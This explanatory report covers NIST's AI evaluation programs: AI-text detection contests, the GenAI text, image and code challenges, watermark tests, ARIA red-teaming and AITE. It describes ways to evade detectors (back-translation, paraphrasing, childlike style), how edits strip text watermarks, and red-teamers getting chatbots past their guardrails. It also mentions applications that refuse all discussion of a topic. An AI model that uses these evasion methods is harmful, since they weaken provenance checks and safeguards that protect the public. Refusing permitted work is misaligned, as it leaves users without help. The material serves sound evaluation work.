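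The RAID contest described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* is therefore best read as a measure of detection under favorable conditions. Several of its 23 detectors caught over 99% of AI texts with a 5% false positive rate, but their training data had included every type of text and every language model in the test. As of March 2026, there was still too little evidence to say how much worse detectors perform on text from a new model, according to *Detecting the Machine*.

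NIST's pilot may have the same problem, since a detector could have learned the habits of the few assessors who wrote the pilot's human summaries. The results of b3cd9 and the PAN winners show that software can detect AI text very well in a test, but a buyer would still have to check it on the kind of text they want to screen.

Calibration was a problem at PAN too. On the 2026 test, one of Thorat's detectors had an AUC of 0.989, slightly below the 0.993 of the version that came second, but its accuracy was only about 80%, compared with 96% for that version. It ranked the texts in nearly the right order, but too many of its scores were on the wrong side of 0.5. Thorat recalibrated the better detector with a separate set of texts, which helped on PAN's main test but slightly lowered its average on ELOQUENT's texts, so calibration, like detection, may not carry over to new material.

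### Disguised text, edited text and unusual writers

Some of the simplest ways to evade AI-text detectors are among the most effective. In the 2025 ELOQUENT contest, two teams had a model translate AI text into another language and back. On average, PAN's detectors missed more than 60% of the texts in each team's best entry, but only 28% in a third entry made in a similar way. Asking a model to write as an invented person hardly helped, and the detectors missed only 8% of those texts. These figures are rough because each entry had 22 texts.

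PAN's organizers tried other disguises and found that telling a model to write like a seven-year-old usually fooled the detectors. Software that paraphrases AI text worked even better but often produced gibberish. The winning detector missed 42% of the paraphrased texts, but the other disguises didn't affect it.

Detectors also wrongly flagged an average of 15% of ELOQUENT's 22 human texts as machine-written. The texts included spam letters, a Nobel speech and part of the Maastricht Treaty, but almost all the false alarms came from the treaty and an introduction to large language models. A legal department using such a detector could get far more false alarms than the detector's published error rate suggests.

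The pilot left out texts that people and AI had produced together, and other tests suggest that these are hard to classify. On BEEMO, a collection of edited machine-written texts, Thorat's three detectors had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.88, compared with about 0.99 on PAN's main test. In PAN's second task in 2025, detectors had to sort texts into six types, such as human writing that a machine had polished or machine writing that a person had edited. The best of 21 detectors scored only 0.65 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. This score is not comparable with the AUCs because choosing among six types is harder than choosing between two.

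The pilot also can't show whether detectors more often mistake the work of second-language writers for AI text. Many detectors use predictable wording as evidence that a machine wrote a text. Condrey's, for example, measures how well a text compresses, because AI text tends to be more predictable and compresses better. A student with a small English vocabulary also writes predictable sentences, so might be flagged more often. To test this, NIST would need texts by such writers.

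*Who Writes What* (2025) compares how well ten detectors perform across writers' backgrounds and AI models. In one academic field, the accuracy of RADAR, one of NIST's two baseline detectors, ranged from 0.52 to 0.78 depending on which of six related models wrote the AI text. Another detector, Binoculars, stayed between 0.92 and 0.95. Generator teams that tuned their text to beat RADAR may therefore have been tuning it against a weak detector.

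Some people may detect AI text better than RADAR does. The pilot had no human judges, but *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing can reliably recognize AI text. The study relied on a handful of hired experts, so it does not show that an ordinary teacher or editor could do the same.

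## The GenAI program since the pilot, from believable text to watermarks

Only software judged the texts in the GenAI pilot. For its next text challenge, NIST also plans to recruit human readers to rate how much they believe a text. The *2025 NIST GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Seo, Iyer and Lee, 2025) described the first version of the challenge, which NIST revised in February 2026 (NIST, 2026).

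The program has also moved beyond text. According to NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program (GenAI)* (2025), one ITL division runs challenges on text, images and code, and NIST has since announced others on audio and image watermarks. Because of the September 2026 executive order, the program's home page now has "super intelligence" in place of "AI", resulting in phrases such as "an super intelligence testing and evaluation (T&E) program".

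### Three roles in the text challenge

In the pilot, each generator team chose both its model and its prompts, so if its summaries fooled the detectors, nobody could tell which of the two deserved the credit. The new challenge separates them:

1. Generator teams hand over a complete system as a Docker image, the same kind of package that Dioptra's workers run in.
2. Prompter teams receive a list of topic statements. For each statement they write one prompt for an accurate narrative and one for a misleading narrative that the general public would believe.
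3. The generators turn these prompts into narratives.
4. The discriminators, also in containers, give each narrative two scores. One is the likelihood that AI wrote it, and the other is its **believability score**, the estimated share of readers who would believe its main message.

Each generator team has to register together with a prompter team and submit its own prompts. If NIST ran four teams' prompts on five generators, it would have 20 combinations and could see whether one team's prompts worked well on every model or only on its partner's.

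NIST will run the systems on its own servers, on hidden data and normally without a network connection, much as it did in TrojAI. This solves several problems of the pilot. Discriminator teams can't see the test items, and NIST can run an early detector on a later test set, which it couldn't do when teams uploaded only their scores. NIST also plans to name the teams in its report and requires a description of every generator and discriminator, so readers may now learn how the best ones work.

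Other rules limit how widely the results will apply. Teams may use only models from US companies or institutions, which rules out Chinese models such as Qwen, even if an American team has fine-tuned them. A real spammer, though, can use whatever model is cheapest. Teams also can't enter an unmodified commercial model, because NIST will run models like GPT, Claude and Gemini itself for comparison. They may build a more elaborate system around one of these models, but NIST will let that system connect only to that model.

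### From deceiving detectors to confusing them

Under the first plan, a generator succeeded if its AUC was 0.5 or lower and its Brier score was 0.25 or higher. That covered both kinds of success described for the pilot: matching human writing and passing as more human than real human writing. Under the revised plan, a generator's AUC should be as close as possible to 0.5 and its Brier score as close as possible to 0.25. NIST now treats an extreme misclassification as "an artifact of over-deception", not as evidence of human-like writing.

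The change makes sense for a contest about the quality of AI writing, since a reversed ranking is easy to undo. But a Brier score of 0.25 does not prove that a detector failed to distinguish AI text from human text. A detector that gives a score of 1 to three-quarters of the AI texts and 0 to the rest identifies most of them, yet its Brier score on the AI texts is 0.25, the same as if it had given each one 0.5. NIST also needs AUC to tell these cases apart.

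The challenge's web page still listed the old criteria in mid-2026. NIST called the revised plan preliminary there and promised to finalize it after a discussion with the registered teams, so the rules could change again.

### How NIST plans to measure belief

NIST will check the believability scores against ratings from people. In the first plan, NIST (2025) asked each reader for a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.2 means "I strongly disbelieve it", 0.4 to 0.6 means "Unsure", and above 0.8 means "I strongly believe it". The revised plan keeps this scale.

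Neither version gives the number of readers, a way of recruiting them or a formula for scoring a forecast. These gaps matter because a reader gives a personal degree of belief, while a discriminator predicts what share of the public will believe the text. To compare the two, NIST has to decide which ratings count as belief.

Suppose ten readers rate a narrative 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.7, 0.65, 0.5, 0.5, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.1. Their average is 0.56. Five ratings are above 0.6, so half the readers at least lean toward believing the narrative, but only two believe it strongly. A forecast of 0.5 is exactly right if the target is the share who at least lean toward belief, slightly too low if it is the average, and far too high if it is the share who believe strongly. The first plan mentioned the share of people with "high degrees of belief", which could mean either 0.5 or 0.2 here.

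### Scoring a believability forecast

One reasonable method counts every rating above 0.6 as belief. If $b_{ir}$ is the rating that reader $r$ gives to narrative $i$, and $R$ people read each narrative, the share of believers is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbf{1}[b_{ir} > 0.6]$$

The forecasts $f_i$ for $n$ narratives can then get a score like the Brier score, with 0 as the best result:

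$$\text{Error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - s_i)^2$$

This is an illustration, not NIST's formula. In the table, discriminator A is off by 0.05 each time, and discriminator B always predicts half of the true share:

| Narrative | Kind | Share who believe it | Forecast by A | Forecast by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accurate | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Misleading | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Misleading | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
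| 4 | Accurate | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| **Error** | | | 0.0025 | 0.084 |
| **Correlation with readers** | | | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| **Average for misleading texts** | | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

A's forecasts are much better. B's error is larger than the 0.033 that a discriminator would get by answering 0.55 every time. Yet B has the higher correlation, because correlation, like AUC, doesn't depend on the general level of the scores. B would therefore have done slightly better under the first plan, which required forecasts that "correlate well" with public belief.

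The revised plan could favor B by a wide margin. It drops the correlation and counts a discriminator as successful if it gives "lower believability scores" to inaccurate or misleading content. But the discriminator's job is to predict what people believe, and people often believe false things, so this criterion would suit a fact-checker better. In the example, 80% of readers believe the second narrative, and B looks better than A only because it gets this wrong. A discriminator that gave every text a 0 would get a perfect result. NIST would do better to score the predictions against the readers' answers and test separately how well discriminators spot falsehoods.

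NIST's file format may also give discriminators a shortcut. In the prompt files, a field for truthfulness is 0 for accurate narratives and, confusingly, 1 for misleading ones. The sample output for discriminators labels narratives 00001_0 and 00001_1. If the last digit means the same thing there, a discriminator could use the label to identify which narrative was supposed to mislead. The digit may only be a counter. NIST could remove the risk by shuffling the labels.

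### How many readers would it take?

With few readers, even a perfect forecast gets a poor score. If a share $s$ of the public believes a narrative and $R$ random people rate it, the measured share differs from $s$ by chance, and the average squared difference is

$$\frac{s(1-s)}{R}$$

For a narrative that half of the public believes, this is 0.025 with ten readers, ten times A's total error in the table. With 100 readers it falls to 0.0025, about the same as A's error. But 100 readers for each of 1,000 narratives means 100,000 ratings, which is a lot for a government program with a tight budget.

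*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports an early survey of this kind, which needed fewer people because it only compared the average credibility of news stories written by three versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Two hundred people rated each version's stories, which is enough for that comparison but not to estimate how many people believe each story. The readers' reasons varied a lot. One trusted a story because it cited government officials, while another relied on "gut feelings".

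Forecasting such reactions is hard. *Beyond Belief* (2026) compared an automatic judge's trust scores with human ratings and found a correlation of only 0.22. In a second test, two people compared pairs of texts, each with one text the judge had accepted and one it had rejected. Both people preferred the same text in 46 pairs, and in 29 of those (63%) it was the accepted one, which could be due to chance. The judge rated trustworthiness and was not built for NIST's task, so a specialized discriminator might do better.

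A discriminator's two scores may also measure partly the same thing. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), simulated readers rated 2,778 claims, and the claims they rated more likely to be AI-written tended to get lower ratings for believability (r = −0.78). If people react the same way, text that is hard to detect as AI-written will usually also be more believable. That would help explain why NIST lists high believability among the signs that a generator's writing is "human-like".

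### Should NIST ask for persuasive falsehoods?

Half of a prompter's job is to get AI systems to write falsehoods that people will believe. The prompts that do this best could be just as useful to a propagandist. NIST addressed this concern in a footnote to the first plan, saying that developers can use the resulting narratives to train detectors. The same response appears on the challenge's web page but not in the revised plan.

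The argument is fair, though limited. Developers building a filter for misleading AI text need examples of known origin, ideally with a measure of how many people each one convinced. A contest can supply both, and NIST can control who gets the material, which nobody can do with a real propaganda campaign.

That control also weakens the argument, since detectors can't learn from narratives their developers don't get. NIST plans to give teams a development set with human believability ratings, but it may never release the full test set. Keeping the falsehoods private reduces both the risk and the benefit. In any case, teams keep the prompts they wrote, and the rules allow them to publish their research.

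Discriminators in the contest also don't have to judge whether a narrative is misleading. A detector could win by recognizing AI text and predicting belief, without being able to tell true narratives from false ones. If NIST's purpose is to help detectors recognize misleading narratives, a third score for truthfulness would test this directly.

The risk from better prompts may be modest. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* tested the effect of giving a model a list of 48 misinformation strategies. The list made the model's false claims more believable to simulated readers by an average of 0.108 points on a seven-point scale, the largest gain from any single step. Real people might react more strongly, but the result suggests that a propagandist would gain little from the contest's prompts, and that the case for the contest depends mainly on how much data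 NIST shares.

### A schedule that keeps moving

| Stage | Plan of September 2025 | Plan of February 2026 | Web page in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | October 15 to December 31, 2025 | March 9 to 31, 2026 | March 9 to April 30, 2026 |
| Round-table | January 21, 2026 | April 27, 2026 | July 2026 |
| Dry run | January 28 to March 25, 2026 | May 25 to June 30, 2026 | September to October 2026 |
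| Scored rounds | April 22 to June 17, 2026 | July 27 to August 31 and September 28 to October 30, 2026 | No dates |

In October 2026, the program's home page listed the text challenge as ongoing, with a launch that month. But NIST also wrote on the page that dry-run submissions "will be available soon", so the October launch seems to refer to the practice round. NIST had published no dates for the scored rounds, and it has not explained the delays. A lapse in federal funding, during which NIST stopped updating most of its website, may have contributed.

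### The image pilot

NIST started an image pilot in March 2025 with the same two sides as the text pilot. Generator teams received short descriptions of scenes with people, such as a young man with glasses looking up at the sky, and had to produce up to ten realistic images for each. Under the plan (NIST, 2025), one image had to use NIST's description word for word. For the others, the system could rewrite the description automatically and add one or two sample pictures. NIST can compare that image with the rest to see how much a better prompt helps.

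Some of the rules prevent detectors from succeeding for the wrong reasons. A photograph usually carries hidden data about the camera, which would immediately identify it as real, so NIST removes this information from generated images before the detectors get them. The ten images for a topic must also have ten different sizes from a fixed list, which NIST presumably chose so that detectors could not recognize AI images by their shape. For example, the list includes 1920 by 804 pixels, a widescreen film format, and some of the real images are movie frames.

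The detectors scored each image from 0 to 1. The measures in NIST's *GenAI Image Discriminators Evalplan* (2025) are AUC, BrierT, BrierN, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%, and the **equal error rate**. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of AI images a detector misses equals the share of real images it falsely flags. In the six-text example from the first section, it is 33%, because at a threshold of 0.45 the detector misses one of three AI texts and flags one of three human texts.

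Teams also had to put their preferred threshold in the name of each results file, a small but useful addition because AUC does not specify one.

The image pilot covered only images made entirely by AI, not deepfakes made by altering a real picture, which OpenMFC had tested. NIST does not appear to have published its results. In October 2026, the two publications on the program's home page were both about the text pilot. The page also listed a new image challenge, again with generators and detectors, as "Coming Soon".

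### The code pilot

The code pilot has generators but no detectors. *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot): Code Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Fontana, Lee and colleagues, describes a task in which AI writes tests for small Python programs. A good test should pass a correct program and expose a faulty one, so a computer can do all the scoring.

For each of 50 problems, the AI gets only a written specification of a program. Forty of the programs are simple, with at most 15 lines each, and the other ten have one or two functions of up to 30 lines each (NIST, 2025). NIST keeps three versions of each program hidden. One is correct, one contains a planted error, and one lacks the checks that should reject invalid input.

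NIST illustrates this with a function that adds two whole numbers and must raise a "TypeError" for anything else. A sample test checks that `add(2, 3)` gives 5 and that `add("abc", 5)` raises the error:

| Hidden program | `add(2, 3)` | `add("abc", 5)` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | Raises the error | Passes, as it should |
| Planted error, which adds the second number twice | 8 | Raises the error | Test finds the fault |
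| No input checks | 5 | Raises the error anyway | Test misses the fault |

The test misses the fault in the last program because Python raises an error when adding a word to a number, even if the program has no check. A version of the test on the challenge's web page uses `add("abc", "def")` instead. Python can join two words, so the faulty program returns "abcdef" without an error, and the test detects the fault.

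NIST reports five scores:

- the share of problems with a correct test
- the share where a correct test also finds the planted error
- the share where it finds both faults
- the share where it finds both and runs every line of the correct program
- the average share of lines that correct tests run

The sample test runs every line of the correct `add` function but counts only toward the first two shares. The share of lines a test runs is therefore a poor measure of quality by itself.

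NIST adapted part of its problem set from HumanEval and MBPP, two public collections from 2021. The `add` example is problem 53 in HumanEval. Language models have probably seen many of these problems in training, although the planted errors are NIST's own. The functions are also so short that the best models may all score near the top.

The pilot had two rounds, from July to September 2025 and from December 2025 to March 2026. Before the second, NIST rewrote some specifications because they did not make clear how a program should handle unusual inputs. In the first round, a test could have been marked wrong even if it followed a reasonable reading of the specification, so a higher score in the second round is not proof of a better system. NIST also raised the daily submission limit from one to ten. It planned to post preliminary results on an online scoreboard after each round. It has set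 no date for a workshop, and no report on the pilot appears on the program's home page.

For the audio challenge, NIST has announced only that it will test generation and detection. There is no published plan, metric or date.

### The image watermark challenge

A **watermark** is a hidden signal that an AI company adds to its system's output so that a detector can identify the output later. The detectors in the pilots had only the content to analyze. Looking for a known signal is easier, but it only works if the company that made the model cooperates.

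In NIST's watermark challenge, an embedder hides a mark in an image and a detector checks whether it is there. The two work together against whoever edits the image in between, whereas the pilot's generators and discriminators competed with each other. NIST listed the launch for October 2026, but that month it was still promising to publish the evaluation plan soon, so the challenge's tasks and metrics are unknown.

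NIST will have to decide who attacks the watermarks, and earlier contests have made different choices. *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* describes a 2024 contest in which 298 teams made 2,722 submissions, trying to remove watermarks with varying levels of knowledge about how they worked. In PAN's *Text Watermarking*, a 2026 contest, teams submitted an embedder and a detector, and the organizers altered the text in between. PAN's arrangement is easier to score, but it has the weakness of any test with fixed attacks.

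### What a watermark test has to trade off

In a contest run by JPEG Trust, embedders receive an image and a random string of 100 bits to hide in it as a watermark. To check an image, a detector reads 100 bits from it and counts how many match the string.

An image without the mark matches about 50 bits by luck, just as 100 coin tosses give about 50 heads. The detector therefore needs a threshold $t$. If each bit of an unmarked image is equally likely to match or not, the chance of a false alarm is

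$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \sum_{k=t}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\frac{1}{2^{100}}$$

Suppose the detector reads 95% of the bits correctly in a fresh image but only 70% after someone has edited it. The threshold then has these effects:

| Matching bits required | False alarms per million unmarked images | Fresh images detected | Edited images detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 28,400 | Nearly all | 99% |
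| 65 | 1,760 | Nearly all | 88% |
| 70 | 39 | Nearly all | 55% |
| 75 | 0.3 | Nearly all | 16% |

With a threshold of 60, the detector finds almost every edited image but would wrongly label 28,400 out of a million real photographs. Raising the threshold to 75 eliminates nearly all of these errors, but the detector then misses most edited images. A test on fresh images alone would not reveal this tradeoff, because every threshold gives nearly perfect results on them.

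A stronger mark survives editing better, so the embedder could avoid the trade-off by changing the image more, in the extreme case by printing a logo across it. Help Net Security's *AI-generated images have a problem of credibility, not creativity* therefore lists visual quality as one of three main criteria, along with detectability and capacity, the amount of information the mark carries. SSIM, a common measure of quality, compares the structure of the marked image with that of the original.

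Using more strings also raises the risk of false matches. A company might give each of a million customers a different string to trace misuse. If the detector compares an unmarked image with all million strings at a threshold of 70, it will find about 39 matches by chance. To avoid these, the detector would need a much higher threshold, and it would then miss more of the edited images.

A fair contest has to hold some of these quantities fixed and compare the rest. It could set a limit on false alarms and a minimum image quality, then rank the systems by how many marks survive each kind of edit. A single average over all criteria would hide the difference between a mark that survives every edit but spoils the image and an invisible mark that is easy to erase.

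### Text watermarks under the EU rules

Since August 2, 2026, the law has required providers of AI systems in the EU to mark AI-generated content. The month before, Anthropic and about 190 other organizations signed a code of practice on how to do so. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026), OpenAI also signed it.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, which builds on one from Google DeepMind. A language model often has several equally good options for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

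The method can leave little of a watermark where only one word is right, as in the answer to a sum or the title of a famous book. The watermark is also weaker in computer code than in ordinary prose. Short texts contain too few word choices for it to be detected confidently.

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. In its tests, the detector was set to flag about 1% of unmarked texts by mistake. As Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports, OpenAI gave these figures:

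| Text | Watermarks detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens (about 150 words) | About 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens (about 300 words) | About 95% |
| After someone changed 25% of the words | 17% |

Detection improves with length about as much as statistics would predict. When a text doubles in length, the signal doubles, but the random variation grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. By that rule, a detector that detects the watermark in 80% of 200-token texts should detect it in about 98% of 400-token texts. OpenAI's figure is a little lower, perhaps because some passages offer few choices of words. For mathematics, OpenAI found "substantially lower" detection rates.

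The drop after editing is more striking, since three-quarters of the words are still the model's own. A possible reason, based on Anthropic's description, is that each choice depends on the words before it, so changing one word also spoils the check on the next few. If the key uses the four preceding words and an editor changes a random quarter of the text, a choice can be checked only if all five words are intact, and the chance of that is $0.75^5$, or 24%. OpenAI's method may differ, but any mark that depends on preceding words is fragile in the same way.

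The loss also makes the remaining flags less reliable. The publisher in the last section had 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of them AI-made. If all 100 came from an OpenAI model, a detector that caught 95% of the marks with a 1% false alarm rate would produce 95 correct flags and nine mistakes. If edits cut the detection rate to 17%, it would produce only 17 correct flags and the same nine mistakes, so about one flag in three would be wrong.

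Anthropic points out that even a correct detection of its watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original. A text without the mark could still come from another company's model.

These figures come from the company that built the watermark, and outsiders can't easily check them. OpenAI is giving its detector only to approved researchers and expert organizations at first, although it plans to release the technology as open source. Anthropic has promised a detection service but was still working out the details in August 2026. NIST's new challenge won't provide an outside check because it covers only images. PAN's contest covers text, but its teams add watermarks to finished political speeches, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI watermark text as the model writes it.

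The format of NIST's new text challenge is already suitable for testing watermark detectors. A company could submit its detector in a sealed container, and NIST could run it on edited, translated and human-written texts without requiring the company to publish its key.

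## ARIA and AITE, tests with human users and tests on hidden data

NIST set up Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to study what happens when people ask a chatbot for advice, argue with it and act on the answer, which GenAI can't measure because it scores finished texts and images. NIST launched the ARIA pilot on May 28, 2024, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). A newer program, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), addresses contamination by testing models on data that NIST keeps hidden, much as TrojAI tested detectors on hidden models.

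### Spoilers, recipes and travel plans

Five organizations entered seven applications in ARIA's pilot, according to NIST. All were text chatbots, and each was built for at least one of three scenarios:

- In TV Spoilers, the application discusses a series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand in for other things a system should keep to itself, such as personal data or dangerous information.
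- In Meal Planner, it suggests food that fits the user's diet. This represents the risks of personalization, such as harmful bias.
- In Pathfinder, it helps plan a trip. The risk here is that a model will confidently state something false.

Using harmless topics made it possible to invite the public to attack the applications, but it also limits what the results show about serious risks. A developer may have trained a model extensively to refuse questions about weapons without training it at all to avoid revealing the ending of *Friends*.

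In its pilot report, NIST (2025) describes three levels of testing:

1. **Model testing** uses a fixed list of prompts. For Meal Planner, these ask for July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, for someone with nut allergies and for a celiac patient, and one asks for them "the more raw, the better".
2. In **red teaming**, people try to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to recommend driving from San Diego to Honolulu.
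3. In **field testing**, people use the application for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a meal they might cook. They chat for as long as they like and then fill in a questionnaire.

The rules are called **guardrails**, and an application can violate them by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content. A TV application that refuses to discuss *Friends* at all violates its guardrails, so an application can't score well by refusing everything.

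The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an online red-teaming round in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled to attack three models, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025).

### From conversations to a score

Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations from the pilot. They answered set questions, such as whether the application had violated a guardrail or given out-of-date information. The testers gave a second opinion in questionnaires.

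NIST combines the two in the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a **measurement tree**, in which each number summarizes the numbers on the branches below it. Every number is between 0 and 10, and higher means riskier. The pilot version covers only the risk that an application is not valid and reliable, or roughly, that it fails to do its job dependably.

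For the TV application, the calculation for field testing goes like this:

1. The field testers' answers give five scores: 5.00 each for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, 1.67 for being inaccurate, and 0 for revealing spoilers.
2. The median of the five is 5.00.
3. The annotators' score for the field conversations is 3.58.
4. The mean of 5.00 and 3.58 is 4.29, which is the field testing score.

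The overall score is the highest of the scores from the three levels. The application scored 2.29 in model testing, 3.55 in red teaming and 4.29 at the remaining level, so its overall score is 4.29.

Taking the mean of the five questionnaire scores would have given 3.33 instead of 5.00. That would have lowered the field testing score to 3.46, made red teaming the highest level, and reduced the overall score to 3.55. Readers can redo the calculation because NIST published the lower branches, which is the main advantage of a tree over a single number on a leaderboard.

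NIST also decided only after the tests which questions would count toward validity. An organizer who has already seen the answers can bias the result, even unintentionally, by choosing which questions count. NIST says it can make this choice at the design stage in future tests.

### What the pilot found

Greenberg and colleagues published trees for three applications, based on 196 annotated sessions and on questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers:

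| Level | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall (highest level)** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

The table is not a ranking. Each application had a different task, and the scores have no margin of error.

Meal Planner did badly on the scripted prompts but fairly well with real users. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons: users missed problems that the annotators spotted, the model performs poorly on single automated prompts, or the prompts don't resemble what people really ask.

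The published scores allow a partial test of the first reason, since annotators also read the field conversations. They answered the same five questions for model testing and field testing, and the averages are:

| Same five questions, annotators only | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Field conversations | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

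Meal Planner looked much better in the field even to the annotators, so users overlooking problems can't explain most of the gap. The three applications seemed very different on the scripted prompts but rather alike in the field conversations. A public benchmark, which has only scripted prompts, would have made Meal Planner look worse than it was for these users and Pathfinder look better. The script had only three prompts for TV, five for travel and eight for meals, so a longer one might have come closer to the field results.

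The pilot also shows how hard it is to establish ground truth for a conversation. In 964 risk judgments, annotators recorded a guardrail violation 185 times and no violation 445 times. In 111 cases they couldn't tell, and in the other 223 they did not reach the question. In a further set of judgments that NIST calls "calibrated", presumably because the annotators had first agreed on how to apply the rule, they found violations in 49 of 267 cases, or 18%. Neither count gives the rate an ordinary user would encounter, because both appear to include conversations in which people were trying to cause violations.

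Other findings are weaker, such as Greenberg and colleagues' claim that superfluous information is a recurring problem. The score for this category is 4.69 for all three applications in red teaming, and 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. Three different systems doing three different tasks are unlikely to score so similarly, so the scores probably reflect the scoring procedure more than the applications. Only two people annotated this category, with 65 annotations in all.

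The pilot's index uses only the answers about helpfulness, accuracy, completeness, satisfaction and broken rules. It leaves out the most direct questions about impact, in which field testers rated how likely they were to cook the meal, watch the show or take the trip, and whether they trusted the application. These questions went to the person who asked for the advice, whereas GenAI plans to measure belief by asking readers about a text someone else requested.

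### The exercise without a public report

Some of the best red teamers from the online round joined a second exercise in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. They attacked systems submitted by four model owners and judged how useful NIST's list of generative AI risks was for red teaming.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the exercise found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. The findings never became public, reportedly for political reasons. Kennedy and colleagues later described how the exercise worked, but identified the sponsor only as an undisclosed US government partner.

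Without a report, outsiders can't tell how serious the 139 failures were, how many were variations on one trick, or whether the developers fixed them. The lack of a report also matters more here than it would for an automated test, which someone else could run again. To repeat this test, an organizer would have to recruit new people and persuade four companies to take part.

### Slow, expensive and hard to repeat

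The ARIA pilot report came out in November 2025, almost 18 months after the launch and about a year after the online red teaming. Developers can replace a model several times in that period, so the report describes how a kind of application behaved more than how a current product behaves.

The test cannot be repeated exactly. NIST reached the applications through their developers' interfaces, and a developer can change the application behind an interface. Testers also differ, and the same person asks better questions the second time. The judging is easier to repeat, because new annotators can read old conversations. In *AI Evaluations*, an early description of ARIA, NIST promised to provide output from all three levels for a small contest on measuring societal impact, which would allow the judging to be repeated.

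The small number of testers also makes the results imprecise. Suppose all 19 field testers use one application and three of them see it break a rule. The observed rate is 16%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 40%. Estimating it to within about five percentage points would take some 200 people for each application. Seven applications would need 1,400 sessions, all of which someone would have to read.

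Mark Przybocki, who worked on NIST's speech tests in the 1990s and now heads the division behind ARIA, defended the approach in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. He said that a single number is often not enough to describe a complex system, and that human testers can reveal effects no one thought to test for. This is the best argument for using human testers despite the drawbacks, because a script covers only the problems its writer imagined, and a field tester with an unusual diet may run into another.

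NIST plans to let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk, which would make the results more useful to each of them but harder to compare. ARIA is not a certification program, so this trade-off is easier to accept than it would be in a contest with a leaderboard. The program is still active, and on September 18, 2026, NIST published an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* that sets out the parts of an ARIA evaluation.

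### How AITE works

AITE needs no human testers. NIST (2026) announced it on July 27, 2026, and scheduled the first evaluation period for August.

AITE has two kinds of participants, data providers and model providers. A data provider brings a dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it, and in return learns how leading models do on that task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others. Both start by writing to NIST and must sign a participation agreement.

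NIST (2026) will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, according to a road map dated July 24. In the early phases, it will choose datasets by how easy they are to add and their likely importance. Any model can enter if it works with NIST's interface. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the agency protects models and data as controlled unclassified information, a category for government material that is neither secret nor public.

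The program is to grow in four phases:

| Phase | Tests and models accepted | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very few | Practice working with outside partners |
| 2 | A small number | Add new kinds of tasks and ways to score them |
| 3 | A large number | Scale up |
| 4 | A large and growing number | Keep up with new needs |

The phases have no dates because their timing depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organizations take part. NIST wants to eventually have hundreds of tests that run automatically.

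Results will go on a public leaderboard with the name of each model and a measure of uncertainty. Both are improvements on the GenAI pilot, which identified teams only by codes and gave no margins of error.

Kelley described AITE as focused on safety, but its first three tests measure accuracy. In each, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, answers a question about pictures.

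### Reading a quantum dot

A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that can trap single electrons, and researchers hope to build quantum computers from them. To set one up, they adjust voltages and watch how the device responds. The resulting image, a charge stability diagram, shows whether the device is acting as one dot, two dots or none. Experts learn to read these diagrams by experience, but relying on them is too slow for a machine with thousands of dots.

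The AITE test has 641 small sections of such diagrams. In the test plan, NIST (2026) asks the model for three probabilities, one for each state. An algorithm based on the physics produced the correct answers, and four experts checked them independently. If $p_{ij}$ is the model's probability for state $j$ in image $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is the correct value, the score is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}(p_{ij}-y_{ij})^2$$

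This is the Brier score from the GenAI pilot, extended to three outcomes. If an image clearly shows a single dot, different answers have these penalties:

| No dot | Single dot | Double dot | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.047 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |

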